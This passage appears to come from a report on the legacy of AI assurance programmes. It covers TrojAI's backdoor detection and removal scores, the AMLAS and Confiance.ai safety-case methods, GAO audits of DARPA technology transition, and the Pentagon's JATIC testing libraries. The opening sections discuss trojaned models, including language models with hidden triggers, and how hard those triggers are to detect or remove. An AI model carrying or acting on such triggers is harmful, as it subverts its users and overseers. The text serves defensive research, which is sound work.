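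The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities were not distorting the programme's scores. That conclusion is reasonable for planted triggers that nearly always work, but less reassuring for the weaker trojans in the Software Engineering Institute's experiments, which may be harder to distinguish from ordinary flaws. A buyer might also want to know about a serious weakness whether or not anyone had planted it.

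### Removing a trojan

NIST scored removal with a measure called Fidelity, which rewards a method for stopping the trojan but penalises it for damaging the model:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Suppose a trojan works every time, and a repair cuts its success rate to 20 per cent but lowers the model's ordinary accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent. Fidelity is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, NIST set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counted.

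The best results were on images. SRI developed software that compares a model's internal values for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures, and corrects the new picture's values if necessary. It leaves the trojan in the model and tries to cancel its effect whenever the model runs. Reese and colleagues give the software's Fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for a simple method that deletes some of the weights. With SRI's software, triggers still worked about 7 per cent of the time.

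Language models were much harder to repair. In December 2024, the leading entry in the removal round had a Fidelity of 0.52, and trojans still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. NIST's example program scored 0.45. These scores overstate how well the programs removed trojans, because the average includes clean models, for which a program that changed nothing would get the maximum score.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that training a smaller model to imitate the original was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. But in the final report, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

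### The claim of success

Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that TrojAI was "successful in achieving its core objectives". They do not list those objectives beside the claim, and whether it is fair depends on what the objectives were. If the aim was to understand the threat and develop the first serious detection methods, the evidence supports the claim. Research on trojans was at a very early stage in 2019, and the performers produced methods that worked well on many kinds of model.

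IARPA had set a harder goal, however. Its fact sheet still described the aim as a quick, accurate and robust detector in November 2024, a month before the performers finished. Some detectors were quick and some were very accurate, but the evidence for robustness is poor. Detectors were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained, and they often failed when the testers moved from one kind of model to another.

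The final report is especially pessimistic about large language models, for which it describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and newer triggers can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. This is compatible with BAIT's perfect score, since the trojans in that round used fixed wording for both the trigger and the response. TrojAI therefore ended without a dependable detector for what had become the most important kind of model.

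The authors include the programme's manager, testers and performers, who all had an interest in its reputation. They were still frank about its failures, and most of the evidence against the broader claim of success comes from their own experiments.

### What the programme left

TrojAI's largest product is its collection of models. NIST published the training sets during the programme, and in August 2020 it announced that it would also release the first round's test and holdout models because the round was over. Some outside researchers have used the published models in their own papers. Once test and holdout models are public, they are no longer suitable for a blind test, so anyone running a new competition has to train more.

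NIST also released 28,235 leftover models, more than all the official sets combined. Over half came from one round on classifying the sentiment of text. Some were spares, while others were not accurate enough or had trojans that did not work reliably. The catalogue entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), warns that the models should not be considered high quality and may be unfit for their stated purpose. They can still be useful for research into imperfect models, as the Software Engineering Institute's work on weaker trojans shows.

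The programme's code on GitHub includes the software that ran NIST's hidden tests and a template for packaging a detector. NIST also required official entries to include a way to retrain the detector on new models, so that it could be used beyond its original round. Another organisation could set up similar tests with the programme's code, but it would need its own computers and hidden models.

NIST maintains the leaderboard, which keeps the results of past rounds. The catalogue entry for the leftover models, issued in May 2025, names Michael Majurski as the contact. He had worked on the tests since at least 2020, so researchers with questions could still reach someone who helped build the datasets. The models are in a shared Google Drive folder, and access depends on someone continuing to maintain it.

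## Confiance.ai in France and the Assuring Autonomy programme in Britain

The American programmes left most of their tools to whichever agency, company or laboratory would maintain them. In Britain and France, the organisers of two similar programmes set up new bodies to carry on the work. Both programmes focused on how engineers should build systems that contain AI and how they can justify relying on them.

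### What each programme promised

The British programme grew out of a 2016 review by Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity. The University of York says the review found that one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems was the difficulty of assuring and regulating them. According to slides by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (2018), the Foundation then gave £10 million for the programme at York, and the university added about £2 million for management and leadership. The slides describe a five-year contract from January 2018, but the programme ran for six years, to 2023.

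The University of York promised research, training and standards when it launched the programme (*AAIP press release*, 2018). It intended other organisations to do a significant part of the work. A second *AAIP press release* (2018), issued the next day, offered up to £500,000 each for as many as ten projects on the safety of robots and autonomous systems.

Confiance.ai had a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024, including €30 million from the French state, according to its launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021). IRT SystemX, a technology research institute, led the work, and the 13 founding partners included Airbus, Renault, Thales and the national computing institute Inria. The partners promised an open and lasting software platform, with methods and tools for designing, validating, deploying and maintaining AI in products whose failure could seriously harm people or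 property.

Both programmes therefore planned to produce guidance and tools, but only York planned to provide training. The French launch announcement did not list training as a product, although Confiance.ai had nine doctoral projects and four postdoctoral researchers by that October, according to a second announcement, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021). The French partners also hoped to make AI products cheaper to develop while guaranteeing that they work properly, but a catalogue of tools is not evidence that they achieved either aim.

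### How AMLAS builds a safety argument

York's method for machine learning is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain how to use it to write a safety case, or structured argument for safety, for a system in a particular environment. Engineers build the argument alongside the component itself, in six stages. Many of the examples in the guidance concern software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car:

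1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole car and work out which ones depend on the learned component. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component has to identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. It may have less to prove if another part of the car provides a backup.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure. The component might have to detect people with at least 93 per cent accuracy and place them within five pixels of their true position, in any expected lighting and whatever their pose.
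3. **Data.** They decide what the data must cover, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. Coverage is demanding. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and use the internal test data to pick one.
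5. **Verification.** People who are independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen, or use formal verification.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. They also plan for errors and broken assumptions. If they assumed daylight, the car has to monitor the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

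Each stage ends with a template that engineers fill in to produce one part of the argument. After a failure, they may have to return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more pictures taken in bright sunlight.

The whole system can be more reliable than its learned component. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car could combine several video frames and accept the majority answer. If a detector were right in 80 per cent of frames and its errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because consecutive frames look much the same, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one will often miss them in the next.

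AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given and leaves engineers to justify how much evidence is enough. Hawkins and colleagues are cautious about the proofs that verification tools produce. Proving that a classifier's answer for one image stays the same when the pixels change slightly provides little evidence of how well it will classify images taken in rain.

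### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. A Swedish team from research institutes and companies spent two years on SMIRK, a simulator-only emergency braking system for cars on rural roads. AMLAS's developers gave the team a workshop, so the test was not completely independent.

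SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. On its own, the network raised 0.21 false alarms per 100 images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1. The team added a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike those used in training. False alarms fell to 0.015 per 100 images, but the cage also rejected some real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the share of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent, still below the limit of 7 per cent.

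Engineers who had not developed the network ran the final tests on 208,884 simulated images. The main argument, in shortened form, is as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK recognises pedestrians within 80 metres | It did so in 94.4% of images, against a requirement of 93% | In the simulated scenes, little varies except the clouds |
| It does not brake for other objects | The safety cage rejected every object that was not a pedestrian | The objects were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, and the cage does not operate within 10 metres |
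| It brakes in time | It braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23 | In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car |

One result is doubtful even for the simulator. Borg and colleagues first required that in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. But when reporting the results, they allowed failures in 3 per cent of sequences instead of 1 per cent. With the safety cage, SMIRK failed in 2.3 per cent, so it met only the looser limit. Outsiders can spot such problems because the team published the whole safety case, along with the code and data.

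The largest doubt is whether the results would hold on a real road. AMLAS requires engineers to show that their test environment is representative, but it does not develop that part of the argument. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The project also shows how much work the method takes and how hard the results are to maintain. Even this simple system needed 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence. Industrial partners worried about liability, so the team largely removed the records of which partner had done what. None of the partners offered to host the 185-gigabyte dataset in the long term, but AI Sweden, a national non-profit organisation, eventually agreed to.

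*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes AMLAS alongside guidance from the aviation regulator EASA. This shows that other researchers know of the method, but the Swedish safety case is much better evidence that outsiders can use it.

### Confiance.ai's method and software

Confiance.ai's method covers many of the same activities, but it is a guide to the whole engineering process, not mainly a way of writing a safety case. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), a paper from the programme's first year, starts with defining the conditions in which a system will work, then covers preparing the data and designing, implementing, evaluating and deploying the algorithm. The programme adapted Arcadia, an existing method for designing complex systems, to connect these activities with software. *MBSE to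 Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* explains that the analysis begins with what engineers need to do, which determines the tools in their workbench.

The partners opened the method and many of the tools to outsiders in March 2024. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists nine groups of components. Some help engineers manage data or monitor a system in service, while others test a model's robustness, explain its answers or estimate how uncertain they are. CEA-List, a French research institute that took part, counted more than 60 components, of which the programme had developed only 30. The programme evaluated the rest and made them easier to find.

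One of the new components was AIMOS, which CEA-List built for metamorphic testing. A metamorphic test changes a model's input in a known way and checks whether the answer changes as it should, whereas an ordinary test compares the answer with the correct one. Suppose a collision-avoidance network advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft approaches from 30 degrees to the left. If the other aircraft approaches from 30 degrees to the right, the network should advise an equally sharp left turn. If it doesn't, the tester has found an inconsistency without having to know which answer is wrong.

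CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports a trial of this kind for Airbus, on 45 networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Forty-two were more than 95 per cent stable, meaning they nearly always gave matching answers to mirrored situations, and the other three were 60 to 70 per cent stable. The test is useful for finding suspect networks, but a stable network is not necessarily safe. A network that never advised a turn would be perfectly stable and would let aircraft collide. The test also covers only a sample of situations, unlike formal verification.

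In a second trial, Renault used AIMOS on models that inspect photographs of rear-axle welds. The software progressively blurred the photographs or changed their exposure, then ranked the models by how stable their answers were. CEA-List reported only that Renault was planning to add AIMOS to its quality control. Two of CEA-List's partners therefore had a practical use for the tool, but both were founding members of the programme.

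Air Liquide, another founder, used generative AI to remove raindrops and snowflakes from pictures of gas bottles and to make night scenes look like day, so that its existing software could count the bottles. IRT SystemX reports a precision above 98 per cent. It also reports fewer errors at night, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

### York after the programme

The University of York's own account of the programme's legacy, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, lists 26 demonstration projects, 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained. The training covered various aspects of machine learning, AI and autonomous systems, so the last figure is not a count of new assurance specialists. York also claims contributions to 14 "research, regulatory and standards publications". That total combines three kinds of document, so it does not show how many standards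 the programme influenced or whether any adopted AMLAS.

In April 2024 York and Lloyd's Register Foundation launched the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes it as a £10 million partnership. John McDermid, who had led the programme, became the Centre's director. York kept its funder and its leader, whereas a DARPA programme's funding stops on its end date and its managers typically move on. Someone is therefore more likely to be available to answer questions about AMLAS and revise it, though the Centre still depends heavily on one charity.

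Outside organisations evidently valued York's expertise, though that does not mean they used its method. The British research funder UK Research and Innovation gave York money for a doctoral training centre in safe AI, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. York was one of 16 universities to receive such funding. The news list on the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page includes a joint project with NATS, which runs air traffic control, and McDermid's selection for the Department for Transport's College of Experts in May 2024.

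### The European Trustworthy AI Association

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, six months after its partners announced plans for a foundation to maintain the tools. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales then led a year of preparation, with further support from the French state. This led to the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit founded in Brussels in September 2025.

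The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) says the association inherited more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools from Confiance.ai. The preparatory team had already made about 30 open-source releases, so maintenance did not stop when the original funding ended. By November 2025, more than 30 organisations had joined, including laboratories in Germany, Norway and Canada, and members share the cost of upkeep. This spreads the risk more widely than relying on a single funder, but it works only if members find the tools worth paying for.

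The association also turned Renault's weld inspection into a public competition. Entrants classified photographs of welds as normal or defective, so that human operators would have fewer to check. IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025) gives the planned dates as March to September 2025 and the first prize as €4,000. According to the association, entrants made more than a thousand submissions and raised the "trust score" from 30 to 85. The score combines several measures chosen by the industrial sponsor, so we cannot tell from the 55-point rise how many more defective welds the best model would catch. Even so, the competition gave people outside the programme a reason to work on one of its problems.

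A working group at the association prepares contributions to international and European standards. Two members, Thales and Airbus, also co-chair a working group on AI at EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, according to Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle* (2026). Their engineers could bring in ideas from Confiance.ai more directly there, but the companies' position does not show that any standard has adopted the programme's method. Thales helped to found the programme, so its praise for it is not independent.

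Training became part of the French legacy later than it did at York. In 2024 the partners were designing a master's course in trustworthy AI with the engineering school CentraleSupélec, and the association now offers training to its members' engineers.

The tools also need to cover newer kinds of AI. Morvan (2024), in *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications*, acknowledges that Confiance.ai did not address generative AI, although some of its results apply there. In June 2026 IRT SystemX announced a 48-month project to fill this gap. *Industrial and responsible AI* (IRT SystemX, 2026) describes plans for about ten industrial trials of generative AI and hybrid AI, with methods and tools that will complement the association's collection. France therefore has a permanent body to maintain the existing tools and another fixed-term project to develop new ones.

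## How audits of defence research track results after funding ends

Most of the evidence about what AI assurance programmes left behind comes from people who ran them or took part. Outsiders have looked more closely at American defence research in general. A think tank traced a group of DARPA programmes in 2001. In 2013 GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how the Pentagon follows up new technology, and in 2015 it reviewed DARPA's record. None of these studies was about AI assurance, but they dealt with the same problem of deciding what counts as a transition and how long to keep checking.

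### How the definition changes the score

GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) covered 20 Pentagon programmes, not including DARPA, that exist to move new technology to military users. Together they committed about $7.9 billion in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. Most took on fairly mature technology, so they had an easier job than a research agency. The programmes that kept figures reported that between 56 and 86 per cent of their projects transitioned. GAO took these rates from programme officials and did not validate them.

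The rates are hard to compare because the programmes defined transition differently. Nearly all counted a project that went to an acquisition programme (the office that develops and buys a particular military system) or directly to troops in the field. Some also counted projects that went to a test centre, a company or another research group for further work. SwampWorks, a Navy programme for high-risk ideas, could count a transition when other Navy researchers continued work on a technology it had shown to be feasible. Joint Capability Technology Demonstration, which graded its projects green, yellow or red, gave a red for "no transition" to a technology that went back to researchers.

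GAO also recorded where 545 projects went in those three years. Its figures allow a rough estimate of what some of the rates would be if only transfers to acquisition programmes and troops counted:

| Programme | Reported rate | Transitions, 2010 to 2012 | To acquisition programmes or troops | Estimated rate under the narrower definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Naval Capabilities | 86% | 57 | 53 | 80% |
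| Joint Capability Technology Demonstration | 80% | 43 | 38 | 71% |
| Air Force Manufacturing Technology | 70–80% | 63 | 39 | 43–50% |
| SwampWorks | 75% | 56 | 13 | 17% |

For SwampWorks, the calculation is 75 × 13/56 = 17 per cent. The estimates are approximate because the reported rates also cover other periods. Even so, SwampWorks looks almost as successful as the Air Force programme under one definition and far less successful under the other, even though the research is the same.

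A strict definition can also make a programme look worse than similar programmes. The Navy's manufacturing programme counted a project only when a manufacturer had put the result to use, and reported 57 per cent of its projects. The Army's equivalent reported 79 per cent.

### What happened after delivery

Most of the 20 programmes stopped tracking a project when they stopped paying for it, or soon afterwards. Their officials generally could not tell GAO whether a technology they had delivered to a weapons programme had been used in the weapon.

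The Navy was an exception. A review board followed up 155 products that Future Naval Capabilities had delivered to acquisition programmes between fiscal years 2006 and 2011. Although Future Naval Capabilities had the highest reported transition rate of any programme, the board found that only 21 per cent of these products had reached the fleet, while 35 per cent were still with the acquisition programmes and 44 per cent had failed to deploy. The board also recorded reasons for the failures, such as a lack of money or a user who had lost interest.

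GAO recommended that the Pentagon make all its transition programmes track their results, including whether the technology had benefited anyone. The Pentagon agreed that programmes should do this but objected to making it a requirement. It argued that tracking would take too much labour, because someone would have to monitor each project for at least two to five years after the research ended. It estimated that each service or agency would need one person working full-time for a year to establish the process, and more staff to follow individual projects. It also pointed out that managers and contracting officers left their posts, that contracts gave it no way to monitor contractors afterwards, and that it had no agreed definition of transition. It said it would continue to measure results "anecdotally".

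GAO replied that the Pentagon could follow a sample of projects or ask military users to report back. This largely answers the objection about labour, especially given how much the programmes were spending. Staff turnover is a more serious obstacle, particularly at DARPA, but it is also a reason to keep written records. The Pentagon had planned a handbook on good practice that might have met part of GAO's concern, but in August 2018 it confirmed that it had dropped the plan, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

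The Pentagon was also reluctant to set targets. It rejected GAO's recommendation of a transition goal for the Rapid Innovation Program, saying a goal would make the programme less flexible.

### GAO's 2015 review of DARPA

GAO tried to calculate how often DARPA's programmes transitioned, starting with the 150 that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. It could not calculate a reliable rate because DARPA had defined and assessed the outcomes inconsistently. Even with better records, a rate based on successfully completed programmes would have left out those that DARPA cancelled.

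DARPA and GAO disagreed, for example, about research on biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships. Nextgov reported that DARPA recorded a transition because the project went on to further development, while GAO recorded no transition because the funding had ended. A similar dispute could arise over an AI toolkit that a Pentagon office accepted and then stopped maintaining.

GAO chose ten of the 150 programmes at random for closer study and identified four factors that contributed to success:

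- There was military or commercial demand for the technology.
- The work belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest.
- The researchers worked with organisations that might take up the result.
- The programme achieved clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered demand and sustained interest the most important factors, and both were generally evident when a programme began. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, but the emphasis on demand is plausible for AI assurance. The armed forces have little reason to adopt a tool for testing AI until they have AI systems to test and someone requires the tests.

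GAO made three recommendations and eventually closed them all as not implemented. The Pentagon gave a different reason for rejecting each one:

- GAO wanted DARPA to assess plans for transition at its regular milestone reviews. The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme, and that a DARPA office helped managers with their plans and recorded each programme's final status.
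- GAO wanted more training in transition for programme managers. The Pentagon preferred training tailored to each programme, which it thought better suited to managers who stay only a few years.
- GAO wanted DARPA to share more technical data from finished programmes through government repositories, including its own Open Catalog. The Pentagon did not want to make DARPA use them, and described the catalogue as experimental.

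Publication therefore remained largely a matter for each programme. DARPA did release GARD's main tools to the public, for instance.

In describing its methods, DARPA says that it starts planning for transition before a programme begins and does not consider its work finished until a technology makes a difference. It also counts technologies as transitioned if they go to civilian users first and reach the armed forces later, so its idea of transition is broader than GAO's.

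### Following one year's new programmes

*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) reports a study that DARPA commissioned from a think tank, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. The researchers used documents and interviews to list 124 unclassified products that DARPA had passed to the armed forces over forty years. In its summary, the institute gives this as about three a year and calls DARPA's performance excellent. But the list cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out the programmes that produced nothing.

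To get a rate, the researchers followed every new programme they could identify from a single year:

1. They chose fiscal 1991. Ten years seemed long enough for a technology to mature, but short enough for them to find the records and the people involved.
2. They went through budget data, statements by DARPA's directors and calls for proposals, and identified 18 new programmes. They deliberately left out one, on countering drugs, as untypical of DARPA.
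3. They interviewed the programme managers, who often put them in touch with contractors and military staff.
4. They classed each programme as transitioned, abandoned or still in development.

Twelve of the 18 (67 per cent) had transitioned, while the researchers had expected about 25 per cent. Only half of the successes were on the list they had compiled earlier, so DARPA's poor records may have hidden successes as well as failures. Richardson blames the poor records on manager turnover, contractors who did not credit DARPA, and technologies that changed so much before entering service that people forgot their origins.

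The 67 per cent rate may be unreliable because DARPA paid for the study and each of the 18 programmes changes the rate by almost six points. Half of the programmes were either meant to get technology into military equipment quickly or run jointly with industry, which probably improved their chances. Without them, the rate was five out of nine, or 56 per cent. Richardson also counted products that a major development programme had adopted but not yet put into service. Many of the Navy's products failed at that stage.

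One of the failures shows why a transition rate does not measure research quality. A programme on synthetic diamond for cooling electronics helped cut the material's price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The armed forces still did not adopt the material, because they would have had to redesign existing equipment to solve a problem they did not consider critical.

Richardson's method would suit AI assurance programmes because it includes failures and relies on interviews as well as official records. On the same ten-year schedule, XAI would be due for a follow-up in 2027, and GARD and TrojAI around 2030. Software probably needs earlier and repeated checks, since a toolkit can gain and lose users within ten years.

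Richardson also recommended that DARPA improve how it recorded transitions and learned from them. Fourteen years later, GAO found that DARPA's records were still inconsistent.

### Audits since 2020

GAO does not appear to have repeated its review of DARPA's transition record, but it has examined other parts of the Pentagon. Its report *Defense Innovation Unit* recommended that the unit, which tries to bring commercial technology into the armed forces, set performance goals and track whether it was meeting them. The unit agreed. Its job is closer to buying technology than to long-range research, so it may find goals easier to set than DARPA would.

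A more recent audit covered the Pentagon's research and engineering office. According to GAO, the office oversees science and technology work for which the Pentagon requested more than $20 billion in fiscal 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the office estimated it knew of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services were developing in fields such as AI. A service could therefore be using an assurance tool in a project the office doesn't know about. Free software is especially hard to trace because nobody has to sign a contract to download it.

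### Five levels of evidence for adoption

Even the Navy's follow-up mostly checked only whether a product had reached the fleet. That is a reasonable measure for a missile seeker or a battery, but a tool for testing AI makes a system safer only if someone runs it and acts on the result. Five levels of evidence can support a claim that an organisation has adopted such a tool.

Suppose a university team writes a program called PatchCheck, which measures how often printed patches hide vehicles from an object detector. The program and all the events in this table are invented:

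| Level | Invented example | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named recipient | The funder announces that a Navy testing office will receive PatchCheck. | The office may never get it. |
| Delivery | The office confirms that it has installed version 2 on its computers. | Nobody may ever run it. |
| Inclusion in another product | A contractor builds PatchCheck into a larger testing package, which it supplies to three military laboratories. | The laboratories may use only other parts of the package. |
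| Use in a named test | A test report on a particular drone records that PatchCheck's patches hid 30 per cent of vehicles from its camera software. | The buyer may ignore the report. |
| A decision changed by that test | The Navy had been ready to buy the drone, but postpones the purchase because of the result and makes the manufacturer retrain the software. | The retrained software may still be unsafe. |

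A tool does not have to pass through the levels in order. An engineer could download PatchCheck and use it in a test without any formal delivery. But a thousand anonymous downloads would not reach even the lowest level, because nobody could name a recipient.

The highest level requires evidence of what the buyer would have done without the test. If the Navy had already decided to postpone the purchase to save money, PatchCheck's result would not have affected that decision, even if officials cited it afterwards. The best evidence would be a record of what the buyer planned before the test and why it changed the plan.

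Outsiders will seldom see such records, since armed forces have good reason to keep the weaknesses of their equipment secret. A tool may therefore have been used even if there is no public evidence at the upper levels. But an announcement that an office has received a tool is not evidence that anyone has tested a system with it.

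## How the Pentagon's AI testing office took up the tools

The best-documented route from the finished programmes into defence use is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). It belongs to a Pentagon office that began in 2022 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and is now called the Super Intelligence Office. JATIC took up three tools that DARPA's Explainable AI and GARD programmes had created or helped to develop: Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK).

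In March 2024 Matt Turek of DARPA called the CDAO a "natural transition partner". According to DefenseScoop, he thought tools given to the CDAO might spread across the Pentagon and could be customised for military needs. The CDAO was therefore meant mainly to distribute the tools.

### What JATIC builds

*DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reported that the CDAO asked companies for JATIC prototypes on 21 November 2022. The CDAO's February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, give the office's reasons. Military testers often knew little about AI, tools were hard to adapt to the Pentagon's many computing environments, and too few tools could simulate realistic operating conditions. A survey of Pentagon programmes had also found widespread interest in shared testing software, even though programmes were already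 paying for their own tools. That interest was promising, since GAO had found that demand was one of the most important factors in DARPA's successful transitions.

The CDAO chose to build a set of Python libraries that testers could combine. The slides list 11 tools from seven developers, and five of the tools already existed as open-source software. Besides the three with a DARPA history, they include a program that looks for mislabelled images and another that turns test results into PowerPoint reports. For organisations without suitable computing systems, JATIC offered RAVEN, a package with storage, a workspace and a record of experiments.

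JATIC tests AI models separately from the systems that use them, beginning with models that classify images or detect objects in them. The CDAO chose this stage of testing because the same tools would be useful for many missions, whereas later stages require more knowledge of each field. A model that passes may still fail in service, for example because its operators misread its output. The CDAO wrote separate guidance on testing complete systems, the people who use them and how well the systems perform in realistic missions.

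None of the 11 tools came from TrojAI or Assured Autonomy. TrojAI's research teams were still working in February 2024, so JATIC could have added one of their detectors later. Much of Assured Autonomy's software deals with whole vehicles and their surroundings, which were outside JATIC's scope. However, verifiers such as Marabou and NNV analyse individual models.

### How MAITE connects the tools

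A tester may want to run one company's detector on another organisation's photographs, alter the photographs with a third developer's tool and score the results with a fourth's. These programs may store images and answers differently, so somebody has to write adapters, code that translates between them. Connecting five models to four testing tools takes 20 adapters if each pair needs its own, but only nine if each model and tool has one adapter to a common format.

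JATIC's common format is called MAITE, short for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five kinds of component:

- A dataset supplies any item on request. Each item consists of an input such as an image, the correct answer and some information about the input.
- A data loader supplies the items in batches, one batch after another.
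- An augmentation takes a batch, alters it and returns it.
- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns its answers.
- A metric compares the model's answers with the correct ones.

MAITE specifies the names of the functions each component must have and the types of data those functions accept and return. Any object with matching functions qualifies, so developers do not have to build on MAITE's own code. Before running a test, they can check for a match with a static type checker, a program that reads code and looks for mismatched data types. Testers can then swap one detector for another without rewriting the rest of the test.

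Kitware's *JATIC* describes problems the company had in connecting XAITK, which needs probabilities from image classifiers. MAITE allowed classifiers to return either probabilities or raw scores, so data of the right type could still have the wrong meaning. If a classifier gives three labels raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the equivalent probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a tool that treated the raw scores as probabilities would be using the wrong numbers. Kitware had to identify which kind each model returned and convert the raw scores.

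Kitware also found that MAITE could convert images into the format a classifier needed but did not convert the classifier's answers back. It argued for a single shared converter, because the tools would work together less well if each company wrote its own.

MAITE has also changed repeatedly, so developers have had to update their tools. IBM adapted its JATIC tool, HEART, to three successive versions of MAITE between July 2024 and January 2025, according to the release notes in Safety's *Heart-library*. A shared interface reduces the number of adapters, but each developer still needs money to maintain its tools.

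The interface is also narrow for a department that now uses many kinds of AI. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's documentation for MAITE 0.9.2, *protocols (by AI problem)*, covers two tasks, image classification and object detection. Someone testing a language model would need further definitions.

### Armory and armory-library

In 2023, Two Six Technologies, the contractor that built Armory for GARD, started a version for JATIC by copying Armory directly. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, a document for JATIC's managers, sets out the company's plans for the copy. The company had first kept the code on JATIC's closed server because the CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source software. It planned to publish the new version as armory-library by the end of 2023 and promised JATIC's other contractors a release every quarter.

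The new version, armory-library, kept Armory's basic procedure of measuring a model's performance on normal inputs, then under attack, then under attack with a defence in place. It still gets its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The biggest change is that programmers now call its functions from their own software, whereas the original ran each test in a container according to a configuration file. The change makes it easier to combine with other JATIC tools, but users have to write more of the test themselves.

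Two Six Technologies left out the tests for poisoned training data that GARD's Armory had included. The documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* describes a library that specialises in attacks on finished models and leaves poisoning to future releases. The additions include saliency maps, which help users see how an attack affects a model, and automatic records of each test's settings and results. DARPA paid for part of the work, and an Army contract for JATIC paid for the rest.

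The promised releases lasted less than a year. The first test versions came out in August 2023, and piwheels' *armory-library*, a page from an index of Python software, dates version 24.6.1 to 26 June 2024. That was still the latest version in May 2026, according to depscope's *armory-library*. Some work probably continued after the release, since Ecosyste.ms recorded 73 changes by three people over a year that ended in 2025.

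The public package has few users. It had 61 downloads a month in 2025, compared with about 230 for the old version it was supposed to replace. In 2026, depscope counted three a week. These figures leave out copies downloaded from JATIC's own server, which is open to people with military, government or federal research centre email addresses. Outsiders cannot judge military use from the public list of reported faults either, because Two Six Labs planned to copy public reports to JATIC's server but keep reports made there private.

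### The Toolbox and HEART

IBM adapted the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for JATIC under the name HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox continues as a separate project. HEART offers testers a smaller selection of the Toolbox's algorithms. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* groups the attacks by whether someone could carry them out in the physical world, how they alter an image, and whether the attacker can see inside the model.

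A smaller selection of attacks makes sense for the people JATIC was trying to help. According to its slides, the CDAO planned to let testers without AI expertise get about 80 to 90 per cent of the way to a solution. Someone who has never attacked a neural network may do better with a few suitable attacks and clear instructions than with the Toolbox's 39 attack modules.

According to IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, HEART's three main parts are attacks that generate adversarial examples, wrappers that make a model compatible with the attacks, and metrics. It apparently omits the Toolbox's attacks that steal models or private training data, which GARD had also excluded. The conference page *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes an emphasis on military uses such as drones and surveillance.

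IBM's main additions help HEART work with other JATIC tools. IBM's *heart_library package* describes one function that converts JATIC's data into the Toolbox's format. IBM also added guides, a record of how each test was done and an application for people who write little code. HEART accepted only three families of object detector until January 2025, when IBM removed that limit so testers could use other detectors written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework.

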